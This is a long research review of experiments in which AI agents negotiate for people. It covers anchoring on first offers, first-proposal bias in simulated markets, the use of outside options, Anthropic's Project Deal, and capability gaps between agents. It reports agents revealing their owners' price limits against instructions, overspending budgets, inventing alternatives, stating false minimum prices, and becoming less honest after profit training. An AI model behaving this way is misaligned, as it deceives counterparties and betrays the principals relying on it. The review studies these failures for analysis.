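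Takenami and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. As a buyer facing a GPT-4o seller that opened high, OpenAI's o1 lost 28 points on the scale above, about the same as GPT-4o's 27. With a warning, o1's loss fell to 14 points, while GPT-4o still lost 22. Alibaba's QwQ lost 18 points without a warning and none with one, compared with 29 and 14 for Qwen2.5, the model it was built on. Reasoning thus helped QwQ in both conditions, but helped o1 only with a warning. Later reasoning models are much stronger, which is a reason to expect less anchoring from them, but o1's result is a reason not to assume it.

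The buyers' agents also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for human negotiators. When Takenami and colleagues looked closely at 50 pairs of GPT-4o dialogues, they found that in 32 pairs the buyer was more satisfied after the seller had opened high, even though it had paid more. In one negotiation over an apartment, the agents settled on 2,150 dollars when the seller opened at 2,550, and on 2,450 when it opened at 2,750. The buyer rated the process and the relationship higher after the 2,750 opening, perhaps because it had talked the seller down by 300 dollars.

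People can make the same mistake. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which students considered a final settlement offer of 12,000 dollars over a faulty car. They were more likely to accept it if the other side had first offered 2,000 than if it had first offered 10,000. But in the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, ambitious openings usually left the other side less satisfied, and some people walked away. That risk gives a negotiator a reason not to ask for too much. If AI delegates don't react this way, ambitious openings become safer, and a party that relies on its delegate's account may never learn that it did badly.

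Giving the agent something else to analyze might protect it better than a warning. Oh and colleagues developed a prompt that makes a buyer's agent estimate the seller's costs and work out how good each possible price would be. This resembles the exercise that Galinsky and Mussweiler gave their students. In negotiations over a single product, the prompt raised the average score of newer buyer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.58 to 1.75. The score combines the price with whether the buyer got the intended item, and its maximum is about 3. Oh and colleagues did not vary the asking price in this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from resistance to anchoring.

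### When the first proposal ends the search

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found a different advantage of being first. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell for businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages them, receives proposals with prices and pays for one. Its task is to find the cheapest order that includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for, since an order missing any of them has no value.

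The restaurants were fictional, and so were the contractors in a second version of the market. The largest markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Across the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models.

Every model in the test of arrival order strongly favoured the first proposal it received, taking it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely taking the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses would then compete on speed instead of quality. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced when it hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5, which is below that range.

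List order affected the strongest models much less. In a separate test with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each position in the search results about equally often. The small open model Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third-listed business 57.1 per cent of the time among restaurants and 66.7 per cent among contractors.

The 10- to 30-fold figure compares how often agents chose the first and third proposals, not how much quality customers gave up. If the competing proposals were as alike as the businesses in the list test, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. Another experiment does point to losses. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable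 businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them.

Accepting the first acceptable proposal is different from anchoring. Suppose that, in the example of the two communities with a shared assistant, A's delegate proposes 75 points of influence for A and 25 for B. If the proposal anchors B's delegate, it may counter with 35 for B when it would otherwise have asked for 50. The delegates then keep bargaining, but around a number that A chose. If B's delegate instead stops at the first acceptable proposal, it takes the 25 points without countering, because B has no outside option and 25 points are better than nothing.

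Warnings and attention to the other side's limits can help against anchoring, but an agent that stops too early needs a rule that makes it wait, for instance until every business has replied or a deadline has passed. With only two parties, there may be no rival proposal to wait for, so the rule would have to require the delegate to make at least one counterproposal before accepting.

### The first draft of a common text

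Unlike a camera sale, a value compromise usually ends in a text, such as the rules for a shared assistant or a school's policy on religious dress, so the closest thing to a first offer is the first draft. Any numbers in the draft can act as anchors, as asking prices do. The drafter also chooses which questions the parties discuss and which words they start from. If A's delegate drafts twenty rules and B's delegate contests five, the other fifteen stand as written.

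None of the negotiation experiments above tested a first draft. The nearest evidence on judgements about right and wrong comes from courts. Orr and Guthrie describe a study in which German judges read about the same alleged rape. The judges gave an average sentence of just under 19 months when the prosecutor demanded 2 months in prison, and nearly 30 months when the prosecutor demanded 34. A similar effect appeared when the demand came from a computer science student, who had no authority.

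Judges are also a fair comparison for an AI mediator, since they are supposed to serve neither side. In an American study, some judges learned that an injured plaintiff had demanded 10 million dollars in failed settlement talks. They awarded 2.21 million on average, while judges who knew only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money awarded 808,000. The demand would have been inadmissible at a trial, so it should not have affected the awards. A mediator that reads one community's opening demand before it writes a draft could make the same error. However, these studies concern numbers, and they do not show whether the wording of a rule anchors people as a figure does.

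A first draft could affect the outcome more or less than an asking price does. *First offers*, a review of the research, notes that an opening offer can give the recipient their first real information about what deals are possible. Communities in conflict over values often know little about what the other side would accept, and anchors are strongest when people have little other information. But when a compromise covers several issues that matter differently to each side, the parties can trade concessions. In the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, the correlation between opening offer and outcome was 0.67 when one side's gain was always the other's loss, and 0.42 when the parties could trade issues or wanted some of the same things. Negotiating over a single rule that one side wants and the other opposes is more like haggling over a price.

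The camera prices allow a rough guess at how much a higher first offer would matter with a shared assistant. Between 18 and 49 per cent of the difference in asking prices carried through to the final price. At the same rate, asking for 80 points instead of 70 would get A another 2 to 5 points. Under Nash's rule, A would need an outside option worth 4 to 10 points more to gain as much. Nobody has shown that the rate for cameras also applies to rules, but making a higher first offer costs much less than having one's own assistant.

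When delegates negotiate, the system's designer can decide which one drafts first. If the designer leaves the order open, the faster agent may draft first, or the one whose party told it to be bold. If a mediator writes the first draft instead, the order in which it reads the parties' submissions could still affect the draft. The mediator could wait until it has heard from everyone, then write several drafts, each starting from a different party's submission. If the drafts differ a lot, the starting point is influencing the result.

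The weaker party could also write the first draft. Galinsky's remark about negotiators with little power suggests that this could help B, but B's delegate needs a good idea of what A would accept. If the delegate expects little and asks for 35 points when A would have agreed to 45, it anchors the talks against B. Writing the first draft also doesn't change A's alternative. If A can run its own assistant, worth 40 points, the draft can only move A's result within the range of 40 to 100 points.

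## Outside options: a house sale in which one side can walk away

Under Nash's rule, each extra point in a party's disagreement payoff adds half a point to its share of the deal. Experiments with people have found a weaker, less consistent effect, and AI agents may not act on an outside option at all.

### Why an alternative may only set a floor

Under the outside-option principle, an alternative that a party can take only by leaving for good matters only if it beats staying.

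The model of alternating offers explains why. Suppose a buyer and a seller divide a sum of 1, and each round of delay multiplies its value by δ. A seller who refuses an offer can either leave and collect an amount *w*, or wait a round and make the next offer herself. Whoever proposes gets 1/(1 + δ), so waiting is worth δ/(1 + δ) to her today. The buyer has to offer only the larger of the two amounts:

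seller's share = max(*w*, δ/(1 + δ))

If δ is 0.9, waiting is worth about 0.47 to the seller. An alternative worth 0.3 then changes nothing, and one worth 0.6 gets her exactly 0.6. If the same alternatives counted as disagreement payoffs, Nash's rule would give her 0.65 and 0.8, respectively.

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared these two predictions. Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrank with each refusal. One player could also end the talks and take a fixed payment, which varied between nothing, less than half the sum and more than half. The outside-option principle predicted the results better than Nash's split did. A payment worth less than half made little difference, while a larger one mainly set a minimum for its holder's share.

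A habit of splitting things equally would also make small payments irrelevant, and *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) found that this habit is strong. Players in the experiment received their disagreement payoffs if they failed to agree, so theory predicts that each extra dollar in a player's disagreement payoff should raise that player's share by fifty cents. Players had earned these payoffs through a repetitive task, which might have made them feel entitled to use them, but they still used them less than predicted when both payoffs were below half the money. The payoffs affected the split least when both players had to make a single demand simultaneously, which made 50–50 the safe guess. Players used their position about as fully as predicted only when they could exchange proposals freely and one of them would have received less from an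 equal split than from disagreeing.

Psychologists have studied the same question in ordinary two-person negotiations. Pinkley, Neale and Bennett (1994), in *The Impact of Alternatives to Settlement in Dyadic Negotiation*, examined how the strength of negotiators' alternatives affects their results. According to Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky (1996), in *Alternatives to Having a BATNA in Dyadic Negotiation*, negotiators with an alternative do better and take a larger share of the pair's total than those without one. But negotiations failed more often when people had both an alternative and either a specific goal or high self-confidence.

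Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options, patience, the risk that talks would break off, and who moved first. Their results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, differences in behaviour tended to be larger where theory predicted larger differences.

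Even a worthless alternative can help a weak party. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, describe an experiment in which pairs divided 20 dollars. Each round of talks cost the weaker player 2 dollars and the stronger player 10 cents, so in theory the stronger player could take nearly everything. Some pairs could also quit, a threat that should not have worried anyone because quitting left both players with nothing except the costs they had run up. By the third game, when the stronger player opened, that player got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of games without the quitting option and in none of the games with it. Weak players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

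A community with no good alternative may rely on the same restraint when it threatens to refuse any deal. An AI delegate might not show that restraint if it works out that the threat is empty.

An outside option can also hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a seller who could sell elsewhere at any time. Buyers who place a low value on the good can no longer prove it by stalling, because the seller might leave. As a result, buyers who value it highly become less willing to accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

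### The same house in six situations

Human bargainers, then, use their alternatives unevenly. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of 240,000 dollars. The buyer could pay at most 235,000 and the seller could accept no less than 225,000, so the zone of possible agreement was 10,000 dollars wide. Neither side knew the other's limit.

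They tested four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times. They compared the results with those from an earlier experiment with people.

People settled at a median of 230,000 dollars, the midpoint, whether they talked freely or exchanged only numbers. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of 225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The median was about 226,000 for o4-mini and about 228,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. When they could talk, sellers running on three of the four models often told the buyer their minimum price, against their instructions.

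Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The curve is S-shaped, with its centre at *d*. The offers move a total distance of 2*b*, *a* sets how fast they move, and *c* sets when. For human buyers and sellers, the centre was within 500 dollars of the midpoint. For buyers running on any of the models, it was at 225,000 dollars.

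The next step was to give the parties unequal power. A strong party had a good alternative and little time pressure, and a weak one had a poor alternative and was in a hurry. When only one side was strong or weak, the other was neutral. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also received a description of the house and the prices of three nearby sales:

| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
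|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

GPT-4o-mini gave the buyer the whole surplus in every situation, while GPT-4.1-nano gave the seller all or nearly all of it. With o4-mini, a seller who had to sell in a recession got $8,700 more than one with plenty of interested buyers.

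Without the description and the nearby prices, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at 225,000 in all six situations, and GPT-4o-mini did so in five. GPT-4.1-nano still settled in the seller's favour, at 231,000 to 235,000.

Across both versions, there are 16 comparisons of a strong seller with a weak one or a strong buyer with a weak one. The median price was the same in 11, moved in the stronger party's favour in two, and moved in the weaker party's favour in three.

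The agents' concessions were just as erratic. The o4-mini buyers made their sharpest concessions when they had the advantage. The GPT-4.1-nano buyers conceded more sensibly when they lacked the details about the house. On a scale from 0 to 1, their peak rate of concession was 0.73 when their bargaining position was weak and 0.26 when it was strong.

The prompts changed the parties' circumstances but not their price limits, so the experiment does not quite show that the models wasted an outside option. The weak seller's prompt described it as wanting to sell "come what may", but still required it to refuse anything below 225,000. The strong buyer's prompt mentioned other houses at around the same price, but still let it pay 235,000. No prompt gave the value of an alternative. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative should matter only if it is better than the deal on the table, so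 an agent that disregarded its alternative was not necessarily wrong.

The buyers also had a reason to stay near 225,000, since the prompts for the unequal situations gave them that figure as their target. But this cannot explain why a desperate seller did better than a confident one, and time pressure should have mattered even with that target. The human results come only from the original, balanced version, so they don't show whether people would have handled the six situations better.

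### Patience, and contracts that lose money

Shah and colleagues write that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to establish that. Liang and Xu's supply-contract study covers a wider range of models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also measures the agents against a calculated equilibrium instead of a midpoint.

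In that study, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. Liang and Xu set the outside options to zero so that one side's advantage would come from being more patient, not from having an alternative to the deal.

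Their benchmark accounts for what each offer reveals. A buyer with high demand wants to pass for one with low demand so that it pays less. If the buyer opens, its order shows which type it is, and the seller accepts in the first round. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. If both types are equally common and each side opens half the time, reaching a deal takes 1.25 rounds on average.

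The agents responded to patience in the direction that theory predicts, but less strongly than it predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's share of the surplus was about 13 per cent in the benchmark and 40 per cent in the agents' deals. When the buyer was much more patient, its share was about 91 per cent in the benchmark and 71 per cent in the agents' deals. The buyer's share therefore differed between the two cases by about 31 points for the agents, compared with 78 in the benchmark. A tendency towards equal division weakened the stronger side's advantage, as it did among the people that Anbarci and Feltovich studied.

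People have sometimes responded even less to differences in patience. In another experiment that Zwick and Mak describe, pairs divided a sum that lost value each round, faster for one player than for the other. In theory, the player who moved first should have received 91 per cent when more patient and 18 per cent when less patient. In the average final offers, however, first movers got more when they were less patient, and an equal split predicted the results better than the theory did. But when delay cost each player a fixed amount per round, the player with the lower cost took about as much as theory predicts. AI agents that act on the discount factors in their prompts may therefore reach unequal deals where people would have ignored the difference in patience.

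Liang and Xu considered four factors: the buyer's demand, which side opened, each side's patience and how advanced the model was. Together these explained 15.4 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience alone explained 13.8 per cent, which is about 90 per cent of the explained variation. The remaining 84.6 per cent came from chance and from differences that the four factors leave out, such as which company made the model.

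When the buyer opened, the opening and final terms were also closely correlated (0.91 for quantity and 0.86 for payment). The buyer's demand affects both, so the opening and final quantities would be correlated even without anchoring. High-demand buyers opened with an average order of 77.8 units and low-demand buyers with 41.6, close to the most profitable orders of 80 and 40. Buyers also got about the same share of the surplus when they opened (54.1 per cent) as when they did not (52.8 per cent).

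Even an outside option that only sets a floor should protect a party from deals that are worse than leaving. In this study leaving was worth nothing, so any contract that lost money was worse than leaving. The prompts told the agents to refuse such contracts, yet the weakest tier accepted them in 19.2 per cent of cases. Most of these cases came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 per cent), which do not reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason, accepted them in 2.9 per cent of cases.

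In 79 per cent of the cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. A high-demand buyer that orders 80 units will sometimes sell fewer, so its expected revenue is about 4,561 dollars, not the 4,800 it would earn by selling all 80 at 60 dollars each. An agent that overlooked this could agree to pay 4,700 dollars and lose about 139 on average while expecting to make 100.

When the same model played both sides, the strongest tier never accepted a losing contract. When the strongest models of different companies faced each other, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in one, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. But in this study a profitable deal always existed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, including some in which the seller's minimum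 was above the buyer's maximum. Both agents should walk away in such cases, but neither knows this at the start. In these negotiations, frontier models sometimes accepted losing deals and sometimes failed to walk away when no profitable deal existed. Communities whose values conflict often don't know beforehand either whether a compromise exists that both could accept.

### Agents that know the other side's position

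An agent may not notice its leverage, or may notice it and fail to turn it into better terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a problem like the second, in which agents knew what the other side wanted most but failed to use that knowledge to get better terms. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Both ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and a repeat of the experiment used DeepSeek-R1. In some conditions, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A good negotiator would use this list to give way on terms that matter little to its own side in exchange for something valuable.

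The list did not help sellers. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a party's ideal deal, giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's average from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, although that drop is small enough to be due to chance. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 22 per cent.

The agents had understood the list. A language model compared their written reasoning with the other side's actual priorities and found that, by the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right about those priorities more than 70 per cent of the time. But when agents moved towards what the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing or lost ground on their own top priorities. Sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred without getting a higher price. The final price followed the first price either side named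 much more closely than it followed how much the parties cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before every offer, to write down one thing it would give and one thing it wanted in return. Deals came no closer to the best available ones, and informed agents failed to agree in 20 per cent of cases, up from 13. This is discouraging for value compromises, which depend on such exchanges.

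Knowing the other side's alternative proved no more useful in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), an experiment in which agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Each agent's limit was its outside option, the price it could get on the open market. Sometimes one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each playing against itself.

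With all five models, the uninformed side took more of the surplus than the informed side, although game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70 per cent of the surplus and sellers got 29 per cent; the rest was lost when talks failed. With GPT-5.5, buyers got 59 per cent and sellers got 41 per cent.

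The opening offers explain much of this. Uninformed agents opened near the favourable end of the range they had received, and about two thirds of these offers were beyond anything their opponent could accept. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. The result may depend on the ranges, which the experimenters chose so that a profitable deal always existed. The older Qwen3-8B also did not show this result. Still, the finding suggests that a party's beliefs about its opponent can affect an agent's bargaining more than the facts do.

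When both sides knew both limits, the five models divided the surplus almost evenly, with buyers getting between 50 and 56 per cent. A price halfway between the two limits rises by fifty cents for every dollar the seller's alternative improves, as under Nash's rule. These are averages, so the agents may not have adjusted the price to the limits each time, but these newer models came much closer to using stated alternatives than the four models in the house sale did.

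### Alternatives that do not exist

A party can also claim an alternative it does not have. In the original house sale, without the added stories about power, agents running on o4-mini made one up 7 per cent of the time, agents running on GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent and people 3 per cent. The differences between these rates are uncertain because Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics, and human annotators agreed with its labels only moderately. In the unequal situations, agents invented alternatives more often when they had no details about the house, possibly because they had fewer facts to argue from.

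The newer models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested seldom told outright lies about their limits, but they often misled. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have sold its rice elsewhere for $1.29 offered it at $1.95 as a "fair price". A Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a false minimum price, about a dollar above its real one. GPT-5.2 scored the informed agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, even against their own interest. Their average scores were between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

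Uninformed agents were slightly trusting, averaging between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust. A second judge, the model GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but gave different scores, so the order is more reliable than the numbers. Despite their trust, the uninformed agents still got the better share, because they had already opened with demanding offers and the informed agents kept conceding.

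Training can remove that protection. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible in these negotiations, with no reward for deception. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money compared with buying elsewhere. A model trained to play both roles wrote almost the same bland pleasantries as the original but made offers past what the other side could afford, which a filter for threatening or false language would have missed.

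In value compromises, some alternatives are easy to check. If a community says it can run its own AI assistant, the other side can ask to see it work. But a community that says it would rather have no shared rules than accept a certain one is describing a conviction, which can't be compared with a market price. False claims of this kind could therefore be more effective than in a sale of rice. A mediator could ask for past cases in which the community made a real sacrifice for that conviction, but this would favour communities that were able to make one.

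### What a weak party gains when agents ignore leverage

Someone who has to sell a house in a recession might welcome an agent that ignores her weak position. With o4-mini and a description of the house, she would have got $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. With GPT-4o-mini, she would have got $225,000, the least she could accept, and so would a seller with every advantage. Her weak position did not lower the price in either case, but whether she got all of the surplus or none of it depended on the model.

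Rawls and Barry object to letting threat advantage decide a bargain, but an agent does not meet their standard just by overlooking it. They ask for terms that people of equal standing could accept, and here one side would have to accept getting nothing from the house sale because of a quirk in a language model. Gauthier thinks leverage should count if nobody gained it by force or theft. Someone who shares his view would also have no reason to accept a price unrelated to either party's position.

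If models favoured each side equally often, a firm with thousands of contracts could expect its gains and losses to even out, but two communities negotiating a single set of rules could not. The tendencies of models are also systematic. When Liang and Xu put models from the same company on both sides, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A party that knows such figures and can choose the system gains an advantage unrelated to its alternatives or arguments. The stronger party is more likely to be able to run the tests and insist on its choice.

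If the AI ignores a strong party's alternative, that party may also leave a shared arrangement that the weak party depends on. A separate program could prevent this by comparing every proposed deal with each party's alternative. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for contracts whenever a firm uses weaker models. But the program needs a figure for how much each alternative is worth, and when a conviction is at stake, the party itself has to supply that figure.

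The designers of a negotiating system can measure beforehand how much the agents affect the result by running the same talks several times, swapping the models between the parties, and then changing only the alternatives. If swapping the models moves the result more than a large change in the alternatives does, the deal is weak evidence of the parties' positions. Value compromises have no fixed buyer and seller, but one party often defends an existing rule while the other wants to change it. None of these experiments tested whether models favour one of those roles, as they favour buyers or sellers.

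## A staff marketplace where some people had weaker agents

Two parties with equally good alternatives can still get unequal deals if one has a better agent. The experiments with cameras and houses showed that some models bargain better than others, but nobody owned the houses or paid for the cameras. In December 2025, Anthropic let its models trade its employees' belongings and secretly gave some employees a weaker model. It published the results as *Project Deal* in April 2026.

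### The same belongings in four markets

Sixty-nine employees took part. Each started with $100 and afterward received a gift card for that amount, plus what they earned from sales and minus what they spent. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. One employee, for example, asked for and got an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without checking back with their owners, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

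The agents traded in four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and employees learned which it was after answering a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

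People who pay for a better agent usually differ from those who don't, for instance in wealth or experience, so it is hard to tell how much the agent affects their results. Here Anthropic assigned the models at random. Many people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare results for the same person with the same belongings.

### Two more deals and a few dollars each

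The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
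| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth 12 to 13 per cent of the price to either side. The effect on the number of deals was larger. There were 782 deals across the four markets, or about 5.7 per person in each market, so two extra deals are more than a third of the average. Assuming that owners would have wanted the extra trades, a weak agent hurt its owner mainly by failing to find or close them.

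The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect that Anthropic estimated from changing only the buyer's model. The two averages cover different items, which may explain much of the difference. Even Anthropic's estimates could be somewhat too high, because only the models, not the deals, were assigned at random, and Opus agents may have been better at spotting good opportunities.

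In two of Anthropic's examples, the better agent also opened higher or held out for more. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and the buyer talked it down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. In one all-Opus market, the bike's seller asked $75, the buyer offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint, $65. If agents often split the difference like this, part of a better agent's advantage comes from making a better opening offer.

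### Equal ratings for unequal deals

The employees rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. On a 7-point scale, people were 0.22 points more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey also asked people to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But with so few people, the result is also consistent with as many as three quarters of such people preferring Opus.

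Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But they may have noticed it and not cared much. They had seen the results of all four markets by the time they ranked the bundles, and someone who got the lamp they wanted may not mind having paid $2 more for it. The survey results fit both explanations. Outside an experiment, people see only one result, which makes a disadvantage harder to notice.

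A community would probably read a set of shared rules more carefully than an employee reads a receipt for ping-pong balls. But it would have no version negotiated by a better delegate to compare them with, so it might notice a clause it dislikes without knowing whether such a delegate could have kept it out.

The volunteers were trading with colleagues at the company that makes the agents, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. Nothing in the market encouraged anyone to exploit anyone else. Higher stakes could make people check their agents more closely, but could also give sellers a reason to look for weak ones. Both models also came from one company, so *Project Deal* could not measure the effect of choosing agents from different companies. Liang and Xu found that this choice can affect the division of the surplus about as much as the choice between a company's stronger and weaker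 models.

### When the gap between agents is wider

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared models that were further apart in capability. They had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

To measure what a mismatch costs, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as weak ones. They then compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal:

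| Pairing | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 6.1% | same |
| Weak buyer, strong seller | 3.0–5.1% | 1.1–2.1% higher |
| Strong buyer, weak seller | 11.3–17.4% | 6.9–14.1% lower |

The weak sellers lost far more than the weak buyers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of the study, describes the largest loss as 14 per cent of profit, but that figure is the fall in the price received. A seller still has to cover its costs, so its profit would fall by a larger share.

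The retail price may explain why weak buyers lost so little. Even a strong buyer got only 6 per cent off from a strong seller, so a buyer who won no discount would lose only that much. A weak seller could lose much more. In *Project Deal*, where used goods had no list price, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount by having the weaker model. An existing rule might work like a list price in a value compromise. With a weak delegate, a community that wants to change the rule can lose only the changes it would otherwise have won, while a community that wants to keep it could lose much more.

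Weak agents also broke their instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, while the other models stayed below 5 per cent. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the harm fell on buyers with less to spend. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900.

A large budget caused a different problem. Buyers' agents often told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller then moved its offers towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept any price they could afford. Their average discounts were up to nine points smaller than those of agents with small budgets. Part of this gap is automatic, since an agent that can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. A community that tells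 its delegate the least it would accept takes a similar risk, because the delegate may reveal that minimum or stop bargaining after reaching it.

These models are old, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is larger than most people would face today. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. It measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The models played three types of game: dividing items, bargaining over a treaty, and deciding together which public projects to fund.

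More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models, so a party cannot assume that a recent model will protect it. Upgrading one side's agent did not reliably leave both sides better off. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when the parties' interests strongly conflicted, results did not improve steadily with capability. Longer reasoning did not reliably get a model a better deal either, which limits how much a rich party can gain by paying for extra computation.

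Of the three games, treaty bargaining is the closest to a value compromise, and capability gaps had a more stable effect there than in the other two. But an earlier version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in negotiating diplomatic accords, apparently an earlier form of the treaty game. It compared the agents' results with a fair benchmark, which for the first two games was the Nash bargaining solution. The results may have changed as the experiments grew, or a stronger agent's advantage in treaty talks may be stable but not small. It is too early to conclude that a text with many clauses protects the side with the weaker delegate.

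### Who writes the instructions

Even if everyone had the same model, some people might instruct it better. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items went for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found an advantage of about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, a difference also well within what chance could produce.

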